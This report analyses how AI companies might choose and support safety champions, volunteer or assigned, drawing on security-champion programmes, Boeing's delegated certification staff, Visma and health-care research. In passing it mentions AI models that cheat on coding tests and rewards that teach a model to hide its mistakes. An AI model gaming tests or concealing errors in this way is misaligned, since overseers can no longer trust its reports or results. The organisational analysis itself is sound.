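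The work is often unpaid and comes on top of a full job. One software engineer told Tahaei and colleagues that promoting privacy was "not part of my job", and that doing it hurt their pay and promotion. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* (2022) recommends giving teams dedicated time and staff for privacy, because otherwise privacy becomes a low priority or is left until after the design is finished. A safety volunteer without protected time has the same problem, particularly just before a release, when safety review matters most but development work is most urgent.

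Success is also hard to prove. Technology companies judge people by measures such as revenue and user numbers, which Ali and colleagues found rarely reflect ethics work. One intern had to find evidence that slowing down a platform's activity would save the company more money than it cost, and never saw evidence strong enough. A safety champion could similarly have to prove that a new reward will cause harm before anyone has trained a model on it.

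Constant resistance is tiring, and 11 of the 12 privacy champions described indifference, annoyance or push-back from others. In *Security Champions: Lessons from Opposite Trenches*, a talk about an established volunteer programme in software security, Hocke and Cano warn of mental overload and of periods when a group of champions loses energy. They suggest breaking difficult topics into smaller pieces and reducing the effort the programme itself demands. They also recommend holding champions' meetings without managers or recordings, so that people can speak openly.

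Volunteers can't order anyone to act on what they find. Hocke and Cano point out that champions have no formal authority over their teammates or the team's priorities, so they have to rely on expertise, information and good relationships. Some people in Ali and colleagues' study did this by avoiding the word "ethics" and offering to help make a better product. This approach should work well in AI development when the safer choice also makes a better product. A model that cheats on its coding tests is less safe and less useful, so the team has its own reasons to fix the problem. The approach works less well when the safer choice means a later release or a less capable model.

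Persuasion also depends on who is listening, and a volunteer inside the product team is at least harder to overlook than a separate team. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large company who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. They also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

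Speaking up can be risky. One interviewee, Sam (a pseudonym), said that openly calling for more brakes on a product was "a risky thing to do" because the normal process did not provide for it. Several participants thought that people from marginalised backgrounds were more exposed to this pressure. In Tahaei and colleagues' study, a female engineer described sending her opinions to her director during meetings so he could raise them for her. If women volunteer more often and also find it harder to be heard, the role could reduce both their chances of promotion and their influence.

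Some people eventually leave. Dave, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, had started his company's AI ethics initiatives. He left after realising that if a problem came to light around a launch, he would have to report it, with no protection and too little seniority to make the decision. One of the privacy champions had also left an earlier job because he disagreed with how a project treated privacy. *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* notes that champions tend to stay at companies that care about privacy and may leave those that treat it poorly. If safety volunteers behave the same way, a company will lose them fastest from the teams with the worst attitudes to safety.

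When a volunteer leaves, contacts and knowledge of past decisions can disappear too, because volunteers often build up the role alone. Reorganisations cause similar damage even when nobody resigns. One intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects other people had already tried. An AI company can reduce the loss by keeping a shared record of the concerns that champions raise and what the team did about them. In teams with two volunteers, the second can act as a deputy.

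### How one company filled the gaps

OWASP, a software security organisation, has published a case study of a security champions programme that ran for four years at a company with more than 15 development teams. At first, the organiser assigned members by asking each team leader to name someone interested in security. The champions had to attend a two-hour meeting every week, with a lecture and homework. Within a few weeks, many had stopped attending. They found the amount of material overwhelming, and some had never been very interested in security.

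The organiser then limited the programme to volunteers and no longer required every team to have a champion. About half of the original members came back. The organiser also held half as many meetings and replaced the lectures with workshops. After that, the champions participated more actively and noticed more security problems in their daily work. But some teams now had no champion, and the company had little oversight of their security. Since each team had started with one champion, perhaps half the teams had none for a time, many more than the four in 20 in the example.

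An incentive closed most of the gap. Projects needed the central security team's approval at several points, and waiting for it sometimes caused delays. The organiser gave champions some of this approval work, so a team with a champion no longer risked those delays. Having a champion remained optional, but most teams now wanted one. Later, the champions taught short sessions on particular vulnerabilities, which some repeated for their own teams. By the end, the programme had more members than the company had teams.

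This is the organiser's own account, and it doesn't include figures on security flaws. The organiser also changed the recruitment, timetable and teaching method at the same time, so volunteering may not be why the meetings became livelier. The effect of the incentive is easier to interpret, because the incentive directly addressed teams' reason for not bothering. In Diekmann's model, it increased how much everyone in the team benefited from having a champion. In the 20-team example, cutting c/b from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the number of uncovered teams from about nine to one or two.

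An AI company could offer a similar benefit by letting trained champions approve low-risk changes that would otherwise wait for the central safety team. But a team that wants a champion to move faster has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and the champion would be approving close colleagues' work. The central team should therefore recheck a random sample of these approvals and keep high-risk decisions for itself.

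## When members are assigned to the role

Managers can assign someone in each team to the role so that safety coverage doesn't depend on who volunteers. This fills every post quickly, but it doesn't in itself give the people assigned time, support or the freedom to object. Evidence from software firms and the aircraft maker Boeing shows that assigned members can easily end up without them.

### The case for assignment

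In the earlier example, volunteering left about four of 20 teams without a champion. If managers assign the role, every team gets one, even those where everyone thinks the risks are exaggerated. The company can also fill the riskiest posts first. When an assigned champion changes jobs, the manager has a vacancy to fill, whereas a volunteer's departure may go unnoticed.

An assigned duty appears in the job description, so the member can point to it when a delivery manager wants to reclaim the hours set aside for safety work. Whoever appraises the member also has a reason to count that work. A company can rotate the duty so that it doesn't keep falling to the person least likely to refuse.

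Assignment also makes one person answerable. After an incident, the company can ask the champion which changes they reviewed, whereas in a team that shares the duty, each member may have thought someone else was checking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a paper on how employers should reward workers who have several duties, likewise concludes that each task should be one worker's responsibility, but for a different reason. Results depend partly on luck, so a worker whose pay depends on a task carries some risk, and an employer who makes two people responsible for the task has to compensate both for that risk.

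UKHSA's guidance shows the weakness of assignment. It requires teams to nominate a champion but only recommends that the champion be interested in security, so a team in which nobody is interested still has to name someone.

### Why safety hours disappear

An assigned champion still has ordinary development work, and usually gets more credit for it than for safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this problem with a model of a worker who divides effort between tasks. The worker earns a reward for each task, but the burden of the work, such as tiredness and lost free time, depends only on total effort.

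The following numbers are invented. Let t1 be the effort an engineer puts into shipping features, and t2 the effort the same engineer puts into safety. A unit of shipping earns 1 in pay and promotion prospects. A unit of safety work earns only 0.2, because appraisers see less of it. The cost of effort is (t1 + t2)²/2, which means that each extra unit is harder than the last. The engineer's net reward is:

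net reward = t1 + 0.2 × t2 − (t1 + t2)²/2

Moving a tenth of a unit of effort from safety to shipping doesn't change the cost, but it adds 0.1 to the reward for shipping and takes only 0.02 from the reward for safety. The engineer gains from every such move, so safety effort, t2, falls to zero. The net reward is then t1 − t1²/2, where t1 is shipping effort. This is highest when t1 is 1, so the engineer puts one unit of effort into shipping and none into safety.

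Caring about safety may not be enough to change this. Suppose the engineer gets private satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of safety work. Safety work is then worth 0.7 a unit, still less than 1, so the engineer makes the same choice. That satisfaction would have to exceed 0.8 a unit before the engineer did any safety work. A volunteer with the same two jobs and the same rewards would also do no safety work.

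The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the tenth hour of safety work is worth as much as the first. But a manager would probably notice a champion who did nothing, and the first few checks would earn more credit than later ones. A real champion would therefore do some safety work, but less than the company wanted, and the least just before a release, when shipping earns the most credit.

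Holmstrom and Milgrom support their model with evidence on how firms design jobs. Research on electronics firms found that they tended to use their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, when each person's sales were hard to measure. This fits the idea that strong rewards for one task draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure, but it doesn't directly show how workers with two duties divide their time.

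### Equal credit, protected time or a separate job

If shipping and safety both earned a reward of 1 per unit of work, an engineer with no personal interest in safety would gain nothing by favouring either. The engineer would do one unit of work in total and could divide it however the company asked. Cutting the reward for shipping to 0.2 would also make the two rewards equal, but the engineer would then do only 0.2 units of work. A company that wants both tasks done should therefore raise the reward for safety, not just lower the reward for shipping.

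Rewarding safety work is hard because it is difficult to measure. In the model, a worker who dislikes risk bears a cost of ½ × r × α² × σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk, α is the weight the employer gives to a performance measure, and σ² is how much luck affects that measure. Raising the weight on safety from 0.2 to 1 multiplies this cost by 25. The company has to make up for this cost in salary, or people will avoid the role. The problem is worst if a champion's appraisal depends on whether an AI model later misbehaves, because one champion has little control over that.

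Counting completed reviews leaves less to luck but can reward careless work. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss how teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. Similarly, a champion could meet a weekly target of 30 reviews by skimming them all. In a better appraisal, a specialist would also reread a few of the reviews and judge whether the champion asked the right questions.

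When an important part of a job can't be measured, the best contract in the model may be a fixed wage with no bonus. This assumes that people will willingly do some work without a bonus and divide it among tasks as the employer wishes. An AI company is unlikely to stop rewarding releases altogether, but it could stop tying a champion's own bonus to the release date.

Protected time instead keeps the competing task out of certain hours. Suppose the company could guarantee that a fifth of the engineer's effort went into safety. Each unit of effort would then earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the engineer would do 0.84 units of work, of which about 0.17 would be safety. However, a champion may still spend the protected hours thinking about the release. The manager also has to remove a fifth of the champion's delivery work from the plan. Otherwise the champion will either work late or quietly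 use the protected hours for delivery work.

The third option is to make safety someone's whole job. With no shipping work to divide their effort, even a reward of 0.2 produces 0.2 units of safety work, and a person who also privately values safety at 0.5 does 0.7 units, compared with none in the combined job.

| Arrangement | Engineer with no personal interest in safety | Engineer who values safety work at 0.5 a unit |
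|---|---|---|
| Shipping earns 1, safety earns 0.2 | 1 shipping, 0 safety | 1 shipping, 0 safety |
| Both earn 1 | 1 in total, divided as the company asks | 0 shipping, 1.5 safety |
| Same rewards as in the first row, but a fifth of effort goes to safety | 0.67 shipping, 0.17 safety | 0.75 shipping, 0.19 safety |
| Safety is the whole job and earns 0.2 | 0.2 safety | 0.7 safety |

Equal credit can put too much weight on safety, as the 1.5 in the second row shows. An engineer who already cares about safety would stop shipping altogether, while an official credit of 0.5 would be enough to balance the two tasks. Real people wouldn't switch so completely, but a keen volunteer still needs less official credit for safety than a reluctant assigned member.

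Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a more general argument for separate jobs. If two identical workers devote different amounts of effort to a large set of tasks, the employer should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly for results without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. On an AI team, this favours embedded specialists over part-time champions.

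But the model leaves out the main advantage of a champion, which is that developers already know the team's work. It also assumes that the employer can divide the tasks freely. An engineer has to be careful while designing a reward, and a specialist who arrives afterwards can't supply all of that care. Separating the jobs also reduces shipping, since two engineers in the combined job would produce two units between them, but only one unit if one of them moves to safety.

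### Champions without support

Changing the rewards may not be enough if champions can't get help. In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of appointing champions at a large e-commerce company with five software development teams. They used OWASP SAMM, the security model described earlier, to measure how far the teams had adopted recommended practices. They also interviewed champions and developers from every team, 15 interviews in all.

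The researchers found that the teams varied widely in how many secure practices they had adopted. The champions also differed in their knowledge of security and commitment to the role. The champions agreed that neither the company's security experts nor its management gave them enough support. Sasse and colleagues concluded that secure development takes commitment and resources from the whole organisation as well as champions.

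Five teams are too few to show how much of the difference came from the champions. A team with a strong champion may also have had easier software to secure or a more sympathetic manager. The shared complaint about support is more informative, because it came from champions with very different levels of knowledge and commitment. In the OWASP case described earlier, assigned champions stopped attending meetings partly because the organiser gave them too much material. Security staff can therefore be active without responding to what champions need.

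An AI champion probably needs more help than a security champion, because fewer of the questions they face have a standard answer. A champion who suspects that a new reward teaches the model to hide its mistakes may not hear back from the central safety team before their own team starts the training run. A company could measure support by recording how long champions wait for an answer and how often the answer arrives after the team has gone ahead.

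### What managers lose by choosing rule-followers

Assignment also lets the manager decide what kind of person gets the role. A manager who wants to avoid conflict may choose someone who follows the rules and doesn't argue. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017) argue in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* that a company also needs other kinds of people.

The researchers analysed 608 responses to a security survey at a large company. The survey described realistic dilemmas, based on earlier interviews with staff, such as having to send data to a client when the secure method wasn't working. Every answer broke a rule or had some other drawback. They used the answers to sort people into four types. "Hierarchists" relied on existing systems and rules, "Individualists" found their own solutions, and "Egalitarians" worked things out with colleagues. "Fatalists" thought their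 own actions made little difference.

Hierarchists came closest to the usual picture of a security champion, and many had the most active attitude to security. They were also the least likely to add an optional comment to their answers. Only 24.6 per cent did, compared with 43 per cent of Individualists. Many of the comments explained why a rule didn't work. One employee in the operations division wrote that teams shared logins because individual logins might not be working. Security staff who heard only from people who accepted the rules could easily miss such problems.

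The percentages are only a rough guide. Of the 608 people, 267 (44 per cent) commented, which is slightly more than the rate in any of the four groups, perhaps because some people counted as more than one type. The survey covered ordinary staff, and nobody tested how well each type performed as a champion. The case for choosing a mixture of people is therefore inferred from who commented and what they wrote.

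The inference is reasonable for AI development, where rules are newer and more likely to be wrong. Suppose a company requires someone to read 50 samples of a model's behaviour before each reward change. The rule worked when the team made two changes a week, but with AI agents it now makes 20. A champion who only follows rules may skim all 1,000 samples and record that the team complied. A more independent champion may tell the central safety team that nobody can read that many properly, and suggest carefully reading 200 from the riskiest changes.

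Managers might also overlook the Fatalists, who made up 55 per cent of the people in the survey's operations division with the most active attitude to security. The researchers suggest that some of them had "seen it all" and decided that personal effort was sometimes futile. Such people may know where a process fails, but they're unlikely to volunteer. A manager who assigns one of them to the role will probably have to fix something they have complained about before they take the role seriously.

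### Boeing's certification staff

The best-documented example of pressure on assigned safety staff comes from aviation. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets a unit of Boeing employees inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf, through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the FAA in this work. They resemble embedded specialists, except that they have legal authority.

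The arrangement came under close scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an internal Boeing survey from November 2016 that a whistleblower had supplied. Of the more than 520 members of the unit who took part, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, meaning pressure that could change a safety judgment for reasons other than safety. Of those, 80 per cent said they had experienced it in more than one situation.

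Staff blamed heavy workloads, schedules and their "dual role" as Boeing's technical experts and the FAA's representatives. This roughly fits the two-task model, although these employees had a formal duty to put safety first. When Congress questioned Boeing's chief executive about the survey, he emphasised that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. About two in five had nonetheless felt such pressure. Boeing's chief engineer told the committee that managers received recurring training on how to treat the representatives.

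The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes. According to Bloomberg, it covered people working on a range of airliners and did not focus on the 737 MAX. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, a 2022 article from The Seattle Times, says that Boeing engineers also largely failed to tell the FAA about changes to the plane's flight control system. The people who did the safety assessments missed fatal flaws too. A reviewer under no pressure can still approve something dangerous if nobody explains what has changed.

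Problems with the ODA unit went beyond the 737 MAX. Werfelman (2020), in *FAA Says Boeing Pressured Agency Designees*, reports that the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties over the South Carolina plant where Boeing builds the 787. The FAA accused Boeing of putting undue pressure on the people acting on the FAA's behalf there. Most of the proposed penalty, $1.07 million, was for giving the programme an "improper structure". According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $1.2 million to settle the case, a very small sum for a company its size.

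### The 2020 reform and later surveys

In 2020, Congress passed a law that changed how these employees get the role. HeraldNet describes two FAA memos that put the changes into effect in October 2021. One gave the FAA 60 days to approve or reject every person appointed by Boeing or any other company with similar powers. The other required the FAA to give each appointee an adviser from its staff. Until then, the appointees had reported to Boeing managers and often had little or no direct contact with the FAA's technical experts.

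The FAA had good reason to check whom Boeing chose. In 2021, it complained that Boeing had lost experienced engineers during the pandemic and was appointing younger people who lacked the required expertise. A rule that every post must be filled can lead a company to appoint unqualified people when experts are scarce, and AI companies have to compete hard for safety experts.

Boeing and the FAA continued to ask members of the unit about pressure. The table shows the results.

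| Survey | Who carried it out | What members reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | Undue pressure | 39% |
| 2019 | Boeing | Undue pressure from management | 44% |
| 2021 | FAA, with a small sample | Problems including pressure and obstacles to transparency | 35% |
| 2022 | A Harvard professor, for Boeing | Interference from management | Just under 14% |

Some of the fall from 44 to 14 per cent between 2019 and 2022 is probably a real improvement. In 2022, 49 per cent of respondents said that interference had eased, 45 per cent saw no change, and 6 per cent thought it was worse. But the surveys used different samples and terms, and "interference from management" sounds narrower than "undue pressure", which can come from colleagues. One employee told the FAA in 2021 that pressure from design engineers happened "all the time", according to HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety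 independence is under scrutiny by FAA*.

Nonresponse adds uncertainty. Boeing sent the 2022 survey to just over 1,000 engineers, and 71 per cent replied. Those who reported interference made up about 10 per cent of the whole unit. If everyone who didn't reply had also experienced it, the true share would have been about 39 per cent. That is very unlikely, but people who fear their managers have a reason not to answer.

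Fear of retaliation fell more slowly than reported pressure. The share of employees who worried about what would happen if they spoke up fell from 37 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2022. Eugene Soltes, the professor who ran the later survey, said that about 20 per cent of employees report such fear in similar surveys of large multinational companies. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the 2022 figure "a terrible result". Dostert's standard seems more appropriate here, because these employees' main task was to object when they saw a danger. Soltes also found that people who saw interference as a problem mostly gave past examples, which suggests that fear can outlast the behaviour that caused it.

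Boeing's response included about 20 initiatives. One was to tell the whole unit what happened after members raised concerns, to show them that speaking up led to improvements. The FAA also kept up its own pressure on Boeing, renewing the company's authorisation in May 2022 for three years instead of the usual five. A Senate Commerce Committee letter quotes the FAA's plan to review interference and independence, among other things, during that time.

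In January 2024, a panel covering an emergency exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight. A month later, the FAA released a review of Boeing's safety culture by an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 law. The review drew on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of company documents. The experts found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Some interviewees, including members of the ODA unit, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation, even though Boeing had been trying to fix this for several years.

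The FAA accepted all 53 of the experts' recommendations, including 44 addressed to Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). It has since returned some powers to the company. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) reports that the FAA renewed the authorisation for three years from June 2025, after seeing improvements in most of the areas it had monitored. One of the FAA's criteria was that Boeing should have policies against interfering with members of the unit, though it is easier to confirm that a company has such a policy than that its managers follow it.

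In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the regulator issued the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates*, 2025). The FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates for new aeroplanes from July 20, 2026, and said it would continue to assess the company's safety culture.

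### What carries over to AI companies

No regulator lets employees of an AI company approve frontier models on the regulator's behalf. An embedded safety specialist therefore has no outside body to confirm their appointment, advise them, or fine a company that pressures them. Boeing's staff had a regulator to support them even before 2020, though it was often distant, and many still reported pressure. AI staff have less protection, so they probably face pressure too.

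Safety champions in AI teams may face a different form of pressure than Boeing's representatives did. Boeing needed its representatives' approval, so managers had a reason to push for it. A safety champion often doesn't have to approve anything, so colleagues can leave them out of a meeting instead. A company could therefore have very few reports of undue pressure because its champions have no influence. If it later gives them hold power, the authority to stop work until a review has taken place, reported pressure may rise even though safety has improved.

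AI staff also have fewer settled rules to point to than aircraft engineers do, which makes undue pressure harder to recognise. A manager can question a safety judgment in good faith, and either side may struggle to tell when disagreement becomes pressure.

AI companies could copy parts of the 2020 reform internally. The central safety team could approve or reject each person a manager names, and give each person it approves a specialist to consult. This would prevent managers from choosing someone merely because they are agreeable or have time. The protection would be weaker than the FAA's, because the central team works for the same company and its leaders also want the release to succeed.

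Alternating weeks could also be used to check champions who approve low-risk changes, with the central safety team handling these approvals every other week. If champions approved 98 per cent of changes and the central team approved 85 per cent of similar ones, the company would have reason to check whether champions were being pressured or were too lenient. The central team might also be rejecting changes because it doesn't understand the development team's work, so someone would have to read the disputed cases before blaming the champions.

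Surveys of undue pressure should carry over well if the company asks the same questions each year and has an outsider collect the answers. The questions should cover exclusion as well as pressure. For example, they could ask whether a manager took back hours set aside for safety work in the past three months, whether the team made a risky change without telling the champion, and whether anyone asked the champion to soften a written concern.

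Boeing could survey hundreds of people, but the invented AI company has only 20 champions, so its results will be hard to interpret. If each champion had a 40 per cent chance of experiencing pressure in any year, chance alone would move the reported share by 20 percentage points or more in about a quarter of year-to-year comparisons. Results for a single team would also identify its champion. The company would do better to combine several surveys before judging a trend, and to use records that don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak, such as how many protected hours champions used in the two weeks before each release.

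## What comparisons show, and arrangements that combine the two

### Volunteers and assigned members at Visma

The most direct comparison of volunteers and assigned members comes from Visma, a Norwegian business software company that used both in one programme. Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen (2020) describe the programme in *Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma*. Visma was then a federation of around 145 companies with some 300 largely self-managing development teams. Each team had at least one "security engineer", Visma's name for a security champion, who could generally spend 20 per cent of their working time on security. The central security team recommended using volunteers. If nobody came forward, the team's manager appointed someone based on seniority or security experience.

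The appointed champions were generally less interested in security or knew less about it, and the introduction to the role could overwhelm them. They needed more structured preparation than volunteers, who tended to learn the work as they went. These observations come from almost three years of running the programme and from nine two-hour discussions with 78 staff in 2019. Two of the three authors worked for Visma.

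A later and more systematic study, *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects* (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 73 champions at Visma and interviewed 11 people. Voluntary and assigned champions differed notably in their motivations and task descriptions. The researchers also found problems with onboarding, communication and training. But the study relies on self-reports, so it can't show whether teams with volunteers released safer software.

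The comparison is also unreliable because Visma's managers appointed someone only when nobody had volunteered, so the appointed champions came from teams where interest was already low. Suppose, with invented figures, that champions complete 70 per cent of their safety tasks in teams with an interested member and 40 per cent in teams without one, however the company chooses them. Volunteers would then appear to do 30 percentage points better than appointed champions, even though the method of selection made no difference.

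Visma's experience is more informative about time. Only some of its security engineers said they had enough time for security work. Teams where the engineer or the manager could put security work first used the full 20 per cent or more. Others left some of it unused because they had too much development work or too little authority to postpone it. The first group scored higher on Visma's security index, partly because the index penalises teams for skipping security activities.

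Staff also disagreed about whether the security engineer should do all the team's security work or coordinate work that everyone contributed to. The first approach would be dangerous in an AI team, because an engineer who designs a reward may think less carefully about how a model could exploit it if they assume that checking is the champion's job.

### Appointed and emergent champions in health care

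Hospitals and clinics use staff known as champions to persuade colleagues to adopt a new practice, such as a vaccination programme or an electronic record system. Researchers distinguish appointed champions from "emergent" ones, who promote the practice without being asked. Emergent champions resemble volunteers, although some never hold a formal role.

Health research on champions is extensive but rarely compares ways of choosing them. *Inside help* (Miech, Rattray and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 199 articles published between 1980 and 2016, and more than 90 per cent of them recorded only whether a champion was present. The review defined champions as people who generally have an intrinsic interest in the change and work hard for it even without recognition, which hardly describes a reluctant appointee.

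Only four of the studies used random allocation to decide which places had a champion. The table shows their main results.

| Setting | Champion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Homes for older people, Australia | A formally designated champion, together with staff training and a screening process | Staff recognised 87% of residents with depression, against 43% in the control group, but correctly ruled it out in only 28% of the others, against 91% |
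| Units for newborn babies, UK | Volunteer clinicians, whom the researchers trained | Better than the control group on two of four outcomes |
| Primary schools, Canada | A designated teacher | Pupils had 147.5 minutes of physical activity a week, against 104.6 under usual practice |
| Hospital work units, Canada | A local champion | 52% of staff had a flu vaccination, against 41% in units without a champion |

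These trials show that champions can change what colleagues do, including champions whom someone else designated. The tasks differed too much to show which selection method works better.

In the Australian study, if 30 of 100 residents had depression, staff in the champion group would have identified about 26 of them, twice as many as the control group. But they would also have wrongly identified about 50 of the other 70 as depressed, compared with six in the control group. The screening process, rather than the champion, may have caused this. Even so, an AI company that counts only the problems its champions find could reward them for raising many false alarms.

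Champions may not be necessary for a new practice to succeed, although Miech and colleagues concluded that they are "necessary but not sufficient". The Canadian schools that had help from an outside facilitator did not differ significantly from those with their own champion, but with only three or four schools in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference. The facilitator resembles a central safety adviser who visits several AI teams, so the result is at least a reason to test that arrangement alongside champions.

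Appointing champions is common. In *Champions to enhance implementation of clinical and community-based interventions in cancer*, Nicola, Nataliansyah and colleagues (2024) reviewed 74 studies, of which 33 involved assigned champions, 21 volunteers and 13 emergent champions, with some studies including more than one kind. The main obstacles were lack of time, low confidence, poor training, high turnover and a lack of support from leaders. An organisation can reduce most of these obstacles however it chooses its champions.

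One small piece of evidence favours champions who choose the role themselves. *The role of champions in the implementation of technology in healthcare services* (2024), a review of 23 studies, cites research by Yuan and colleagues in which self-chosen champions offered help before anyone asked, while appointed champions mostly waited for colleagues to ask and soon became impatient. An AI safety champion also needs to offer help unasked, since colleagues may not realise that a change to a reward or a test raises a safety question.

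Colleagues' respect for the champion may matter as much as the champion's own interest. *Lessons learned about the effective operationalization of champions as an implementation strategy* (2020) examined a trial that aimed to change prescribing at community health centres. All five centres that improved had engaged, respected champions who could influence prescribers directly or change the centre's habits. The researchers identified this pattern after seeing which centres had improved, so it needs testing elsewhere. The pattern suggests that an AI company should check whether colleagues listen to a volunteer before giving them the role.

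### When a champion becomes too attached to the work

A champion's enthusiasm can also cause trouble. *The role of the organizational champion in achieving health system change* (Hendy and Barlow, 2012) studied three health and social care organisations in England for three years as they introduced telecare, which uses technology to support and monitor people at home. The researchers observed and interviewed the champions and the colleagues involved.

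In the first phase, when telecare affected only a few services, the champions were very effective. They identified strongly with telecare, motivated others and did more than their jobs required. The next phase required them to spread the work across the organisation and share ideas with people from other professions. Some resisted, and telecare stopped spreading. Hendy and Barlow found that champions felt threatened when asked to share their work, and warned against leaving a change to a few individuals.

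*Implementing remote care in the UK* (Hendy, Barlow and Crysanthanki, 2011), a set of slides on the wider research project, gives examples of this attitude. One interviewee complained that some people liked to "hold on to their own little kingdoms". Another, annoyed that senior managers wanted a say, said, "This is not a job; this is my life". The researchers recommended champions for planning and early adoption. For the later stages, they recommended people who cared most about whether the change suited the whole organisation, supported by committed project managers.

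The published findings don't distinguish volunteers from appointees, and someone appointed to a role can become attached to it too. But volunteers are more likely to start with a strong personal commitment. In an AI company, a champion might build a good test of whether models cheat on coding tasks, then object when the central safety team wants to change it for use in every team. The company would need the champion's expertise, but would also need to make clear that the test belongs to the company.

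### Representatives chosen by the workforce

Someone other than a manager or the role holder can choose who fills a safety role. Under British regulations that came into force in 1978, a trade union recognised by an employer can appoint safety representatives from among the employees. The representatives can investigate hazards and colleagues' complaints, raise them with the employer and inspect the workplace, normally every three months. The employer must give them paid time for this work and for training. If at least two representatives ask in writing, the employer must also set up a safety committee.

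Under this arrangement, a manager can't pick someone who won't argue. The representative also has more standing than a lone volunteer, because the union has chosen them to speak for their colleagues.

Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, compared injury rates in British manufacturing plants using a 1990 workplace survey. Plants where unions chose all the employee members of a joint safety committee had about half the injury rate of plants where managers decided on safety without consulting the workforce. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) returned to this evidence in *Trade Unions, Institutional Mediation and Industrial Safety* and concluded, more cautiously, that it is better for unions to choose at least some of a committee's employee members than none.

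Neither analysis can establish that the representatives prevented the injuries. A company that manages safety well may also be more willing to work with a union, which would make the representatives look more effective than they were. But workers in dangerous plants have more reason to join a union, and representatives may encourage colleagues to report injuries that would otherwise go unrecorded. Both would make unionised plants look less safe.

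This evidence is also hard to apply to AI for another reason. Factory workers have a strong reason to choose well because they are choosing someone to protect them from injury. The worst harms from an AI model would mostly affect people outside the company, while the staff may own shares that gain value from a successful release. A team that elects its safety champion might therefore choose someone lenient. Elections would be safer if the central safety team had to approve the winner, though it should have to give reasons for a refusal.

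### How a company could compare the two methods

An AI company could avoid the selection problem by running a trial. It would first ask everyone privately whether they would be willing to be a champion. It would then randomly assign half of the teams with at least one willing person to invite volunteers, and the other half to have the manager choose from the whole team. Every champion would get the same hours, training and access to specialists. The company could then plant similar faults in each team's proposed changes and compare the share that champions caught in the two groups.

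Few companies have enough teams for a precise answer. Suppose the share of faults caught has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across teams. With ten teams in each half, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 26 points. With 150 in each half, which would take every team at a company of Visma's size, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 points. Several AI companies could pool their results if they used comparable faults.

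Even a large trial would not show how to staff a team in which nobody is willing to be the champion. The company could assign a reluctant member, bring in someone from outside the team, or leave the team without a champion. It would have to run a separate comparison of the first two options.

### A required seat with a willing holder

Snyk, which sells software security tools, reports that many companies combine assignment and volunteering by requiring every team to have a champion but letting the developers decide among themselves who it will be. This arrangement fills most of the gaps left by volunteering, and usually produces a champion who is at least willing.

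A team that is required to have a champion still faces the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person hopes that someone else will step forward. If everyone waits, the members have to negotiate, and the newest or most obliging person may end up with the role. A short private poll would help, because it would show who was interested before the group put pressure on anyone.

Some teams will still have no willing member, as Visma found. The manager could then ask a suitable person, who would remain free to refuse. In the leadership experiment, groups did better when a randomly chosen person could decline. If that person refuses, the central safety team could lend a specialist for a few months to show the team what the work involves and find out why nobody wants it. The reason might be fixable, such as an impossible workload.

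Companies can also make the role more attractive before they resort to appointing people. SAFECode, the software industry group, lists several approaches that its members have used successfully, including presenting the role as professional development and opening it to anyone who completes a clear programme of training and certification. Certification would reassure an AI company that a willing champion is also competent, but it would need to test judgment on realistic cases.

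### Four software security programmes

Filling every role is not enough to make a programme work. OWASP's *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs* describes three failures and one success at unnamed companies.

The first company set up its programme mainly to show stakeholders that it was making progress. It named employees as champions and produced many guidelines and checklists, but gave the champions no training, time or budget. A company could do the same and still comply with a rule that every team must have a champion.

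At the second company, champions received some training and rewards such as certificates. But they already had too much development work, and nobody measured their work as champions or checked on their progress. Participation gradually fell until the programme became inactive. The third company started energetically but relied on a few enthusiasts. When they left, nobody had documented their work or planned for their replacement. The company later tried again and still had trouble keeping champions.

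The successful company selected champions for their interest and engagement, not their job title. It trained beginners and advanced members separately, gave champions different levels of responsibility and involved them in building security tools. It tracked training, threat models (analyses of how someone might attack a system) and the vulnerabilities that people inside and outside the company found. The programme survived when champions left because it had standard ways of working.

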